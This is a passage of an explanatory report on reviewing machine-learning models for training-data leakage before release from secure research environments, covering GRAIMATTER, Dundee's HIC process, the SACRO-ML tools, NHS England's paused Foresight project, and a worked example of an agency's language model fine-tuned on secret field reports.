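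Under these proposals, the review starts before anybody trains a model. Researchers and staff first agree how the model will be released. They can make the model safe enough to hand over, or keep it on a secure server and limit who may query it and how often. The organisation responsible for the data approves the plan and agrees how much risk it will accept. Staff also set aside some patients' records for membership tests and never show them to the researchers. An agency that calls in a reviewer only after training can no longer keep records back in this way.

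When the researchers ask to take the model out, they hand over the model, the code that trained it and a description of the data. Staff then carry out several checks:

- They accept only common file formats that they can open and inspect.
- They compare the size of the model file with the size of the training data.
- They read the code, looking for anything that stores records in the model.
- They run the model on the records they set aside. If it does much worse than the researchers reported, it may have memorised its training data.
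- They attack the model, and don't rely on average scores to judge the results.

The size check catches training data left in the model file by mistake, which can happen because some statistical software saves it there by default. The check doesn't help with the agency's model, which is 200 times larger than the reports. DARE UK's guidance makes an exception for some large neural networks for this reason.

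Some simpler models must store records to work. For example, a nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction about a new patient by looking up the most similar past patients. In one of the guidance's scenarios, staff refuse to release a model that predicts hospital patients' chances of survival because anyone could read patients' data out of it.

In another, less convincing scenario, an attacker knows that a member of parliament is a 62-year-old diabetic, asthmatic smoker, and queries a model to learn that he is probably also overweight with slightly high blood pressure. A model trained without his record might predict the same for any man with the same known traits. A better test, given elsewhere in the guidance, is whether the model predicts more accurately for people in its training data than for people outside it.

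After release, staff record the model in a public register and keep a copy of the data and code that produced it. Users accept a licence that forbids them to attack the model. If the model's safety depends on limiting queries, someone from outside tests those limits. The GRAIMATTER team had planned for the worst case, so it didn't expect any environment to adopt every recommendation.

### The two-part assessment at Dundee

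The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) runs one of these environments, and its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes how HIC applies such recommendations. In the first part, the risk assessment, staff mainly check that the researchers understand the risks, that identifying details have been removed from the data, and that contracts and ethical approvals are in order.

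The second part is technical. Staff review a form that the researchers may have started at the beginning of the project, ask for facts such as the model's accuracy and file size, and have an expert attack the model. The expert has full access to the weights and judges the risk by the worst case. Full access is the right assumption when a file is leaving, because the receiver will have it too. HIC reserves the right to refuse the release.

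HIC's public description gives no pass mark. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) explain why one is hard to set in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*. Computer scientists tend to measure how often an attacker would correctly identify somebody, while people who run these environments also worry that an attacker might wrongly believe they had identified someone. The agency should worry about both, because a partner who misread the model's output and leaked the wrong town could put people there in danger.

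HIC also checks incoming models and may ask for evidence that they contain no embedded data. The agency's partner would be wise to do the same, because if the model turned out to hold secrets, the partner might have to hand over or wipe every computer that had stored it.

### What SACRO-ML checks

Staff can automate much of the technical part of a review with SACRO-ML, a free set of tools that grew out of GRAIMATTER. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes the tools under an earlier name, AI-SDC.

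Before training, the first set of tools checks the researcher's settings and warns if they are likely to produce a model that leaks. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, and a group containing one patient reveals that patient's outcome. The environment can set its own limits in a central file. The tools can also detect whether a researcher changed the model between training it and asking to release it.

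The second set attacks the finished model. It starts with structural checks, which take little computing power and give an early warning of problems. It can then run membership tests, including LiRA, and attribute inference attacks, which try to fill in missing details about a person. The example in SACRO-ML's documentation trains 100 reference models to attack a classifier of breast tumours. The software summarises the results in a report for output checkers. The report plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, which shows a checker more than an average score would.

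Anyone following older instructions for sacro-ml should check the version, because its features have changed between releases. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sacro-ml*, the developers removed their tools for differentially private neural networks in version 1.2.3 and added support for PyTorch, the library behind many current models, in 1.3.0. Version 2.0.1, from September 2026, handles classification models built with PyTorch or scikit-learn, a library of simpler methods. It can also run some attacks on other classifiers using a table of their predicted probabilities.

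The documentation doesn't mention language models, and the attacks it describes would not give a model the start of a report to complete or ask it what weather stops a radar. The written guidance also leaves gaps. Ritchie and colleagues set language models aside as less suited to these environments, and the GRAIMATTER recommendations exclude models that researchers adapted from one trained elsewhere, along with attacks that compare the adapted model with the original. The agency's model is an adapted language model, so the agency can use the procedure but needs other tests. Newer guidance may fill the gap. SDC-REBOOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says that a later project, SACRO, simplified the recommendations and that the SDC-REBOOT network now coordinates further work.

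### The pause of NHS England's Foresight

Researchers have trained a model called Foresight inside one of these environments. It learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, its training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions. The trained model stays inside the secure environment. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that results can leave only after a member of NHS staff has checked that they don't identify patients.

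The project stopped before it reached that check. In June 2025 the RCGP (2025), which represents family doctors, questioned the training of an AI on patient data intended for Covid research. A joint committee of doctors' organisations asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the privacy regulator. NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for doctors, that it would pause the project while its data protection officer investigated.

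The project was still paused in 2026, according to *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a campaign group that is fiercely critical of the project but quotes the researchers' account. They had trained several versions of Foresight and measured their performance, but had not yet asked to export even the summary results.

The doctors objected to how the researchers obtained the data for Foresight, so this is not a case of a model being refused release. Attacking the model to see what it retained could not have settled that objection. The case also shows why a review needs a named decision-maker. medConfidential disputes who approved the project, and says the regulator accepted that NHS England was responsible for the data, rather than the research body that had coordinated access.

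medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that a model like this should never leave. Researchers can test it inside and publish what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug, in a form that others can check. This is a good answer when the aim is knowledge. It doesn't help a hospital, or the agency's partner, that needs to run the model on its own new cases.

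### Reviewing the agency's model

Suppose the partner asks for the full weights to summarise field reports written in military shorthand. Before any testing, the reviewer writes down what the partner would receive, what it needs the model for, and which secrets the agency must protect. The official responsible for the reports also sets the highest acceptable chance that the model retains any one listed secret, which is 1% for this uncleared partner. The official sets this limit before testing so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results.

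The reviewer then checks the lineage. The base model's hash matches the developer's public release. The training log lists 2,000 corrections from analysts as well as the 50,000 reports, and some of the corrections quote documents from another archive. The reviewer adds the secrets in those documents to the list, because testers working only from the reports would never have asked about them. The reviewer also finds a checkpoint with running averages of gradients in the folder prepared for the partner and removes the checkpoint.

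The table shows invented results for four of the secrets.

| Secret | Where it appears | Test on this model and the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town of the safe house (A) | One report | Rank all 1,000 towns | The right town rises from 50th to 2nd |
| Radar's weakness in rain (B) | 300 reports | Ask 60 newly worded questions | 41 correct answers, compared with 2 from the original |
| An informant's name | One report | Compare its probability with those of 5,000 similar names | No detectable change |
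| Date of a unit's move | Three reports combined | Ask for the date in many ways | No detectable change |

The first two results are enough to refuse the request. The tests that produce them are quick, so the reviewer should run them before using hundreds of chip-hours on reference models.

The other two results still matter, because the agency could retrain the model without the 301 reports that contain A and B and offer the partner the new version instead. The date is easier to deal with, because if the unit moves in ten days, the agency can wait until then.

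The informant's name needs protection for life, so the agency has to know how reliably its test detects retained names. Engineers make a separate copy of the model retain 60 invented names, and the testers find 54 of them. The test's power, or its chance of detecting a retained name, is therefore at least about 81%, with 95% confidence. If there was an even chance before the test that the model had retained the informant's name, the chance after a clean result is still up to 16%, far above the limit. Reducing it to 1% would require a power of 99%, and to demonstrate that with the same confidence, the testers would have to find all of about 300 planted names.

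### Choosing how to release it

The agency has five options, and each needs different evidence. The official responsible for the reports always signs, and the table lists who else should.

| Option | Evidence needed | Who else signs | Decision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model inside | Users and computers are cleared for everything in the training data | The system's security officer | Yes, for cleared analysts |
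| Query access | Attacks using as many queries as the receiver will have, and an outside test of the limits | Whoever runs the server | No, because a plain question reveals B |
| Full weights under contract | The receiver may lawfully hold everything in the training data, or tests powerful enough to meet the limit | The receiver and the agency's lawyers | No for this partner, possibly for a cleared ally |
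| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | Lineage of the checkpoint, data, code and settings, and if possible a repeat of the training | The engineer who ran the training and the reviewer who repeated it | Yes, using public documents |
| Open release | The same lineage evidence, checked on the assumption that anybody may get the file | The head of the agency | Possible for the retrained model |

Query access would be safer if a cleared officer read every answer before it went to the partner. That could work for a few summaries a day, but the officer would have to recognise a secret in unfamiliar wording. How well query limits work also depends on where the model runs. According to DARE UK's guidance, attackers can get round limits built into a product more easily than those on a secure web service.

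A contract can forbid the receiver to attack the model, pass it on or use it for another purpose, and the agency can sue if the receiver breaks these terms. It doesn't remove anything from the weights, so it makes most sense when the receiver could lawfully have read the reports anyway.

Given what this partner needs the model for, the agency can start again from the public original model and train it on public military documents, which contain plenty of shorthand. People who have not read the secret reports should choose the documents and settings, and a reviewer can repeat the training outside the boundary. The partner then tries the new model on some of its own field reports. If the summaries are good enough, the partner does not need the information in the secret reports. If they aren't, the agency has to choose between providing officer-checked summaries and giving the partner nothing.

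Under Directive 505, an intelligence agency's chief AI officer must also decide whether each model has a reasonable potential to reveal classified data. The current model clearly does, since it has already revealed B. For the retrained model, the officer can rely on the lineage. GRAIMATTER's recommendations separate the people who want a release from those who accept the risk. Researchers sign a declaration, the environment's staff run the checks, and the organisation responsible for the data approves the controls and the level of risk.

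Each approval should name one file by its hash, one receiver and one form of access. HIC applies this strictly even internally, treating a move between two projects as one request to take the model out and another to bring it in. If the partner later asks for an updated model, or wants to share the original with someone else, the agency should carry out a new review.

### Time, skills and automation

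People who want a model released may object that reviews like this are too slow and need skills that the staff don't have. Both objections have some merit. HIC warns that requests involving models often need several teams and are likely to take longer. The GRAIMATTER team thought a few days' training might be enough for somebody with long experience of machine learning, but probably not for anybody else. According to Ritchie and colleagues, most environments can't afford specialists in each type of output.

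They also point out that models leave secure environments much less often than tables do. A statistician may produce many results in one project, whereas a machine-learning project usually aims for one final model, so staff have time to review it in detail. Not every environment needs its own expert. DARE UK's guidance suggests that environments share a pool of experts, pay outsiders for the most technical work and charge researchers for the cost.

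Staff can also save their effort for the difficult cases. According to the guidance, software should be able to approve about 90% of traditional outputs, a person with modest training can check 9%, and only 1% need an expert statistician. These proportions may not hold for models, and a language model trained on secrets belongs with the 1% that need an expert. For simpler models, SACRO-ML does much of the checking, and researchers have a reason to cooperate because they can expect faster approval if they accept its limits on settings.

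The lack of known data breaches from trained models is a poor reason to skip the review. The GRAIMATTER team searched the literature in 2022 and found no breach caused by a trained model, which it attributed to how new such models were, especially in health care. Researchers have since extracted thousands of pieces of protected health information from models fine-tuned on hospital records. A leak may also go unnoticed, because somebody who holds the weights can query the model in private.

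Automation won't save the agency much time yet, because its testers have to write questions about the reports and judge the answers themselves. The agency can save more time by retraining the model on public documents, which takes a few hours of computing. The reviewer then has to check where the documents came from and who chose them, instead of looking for every secret in 50,000 reports.
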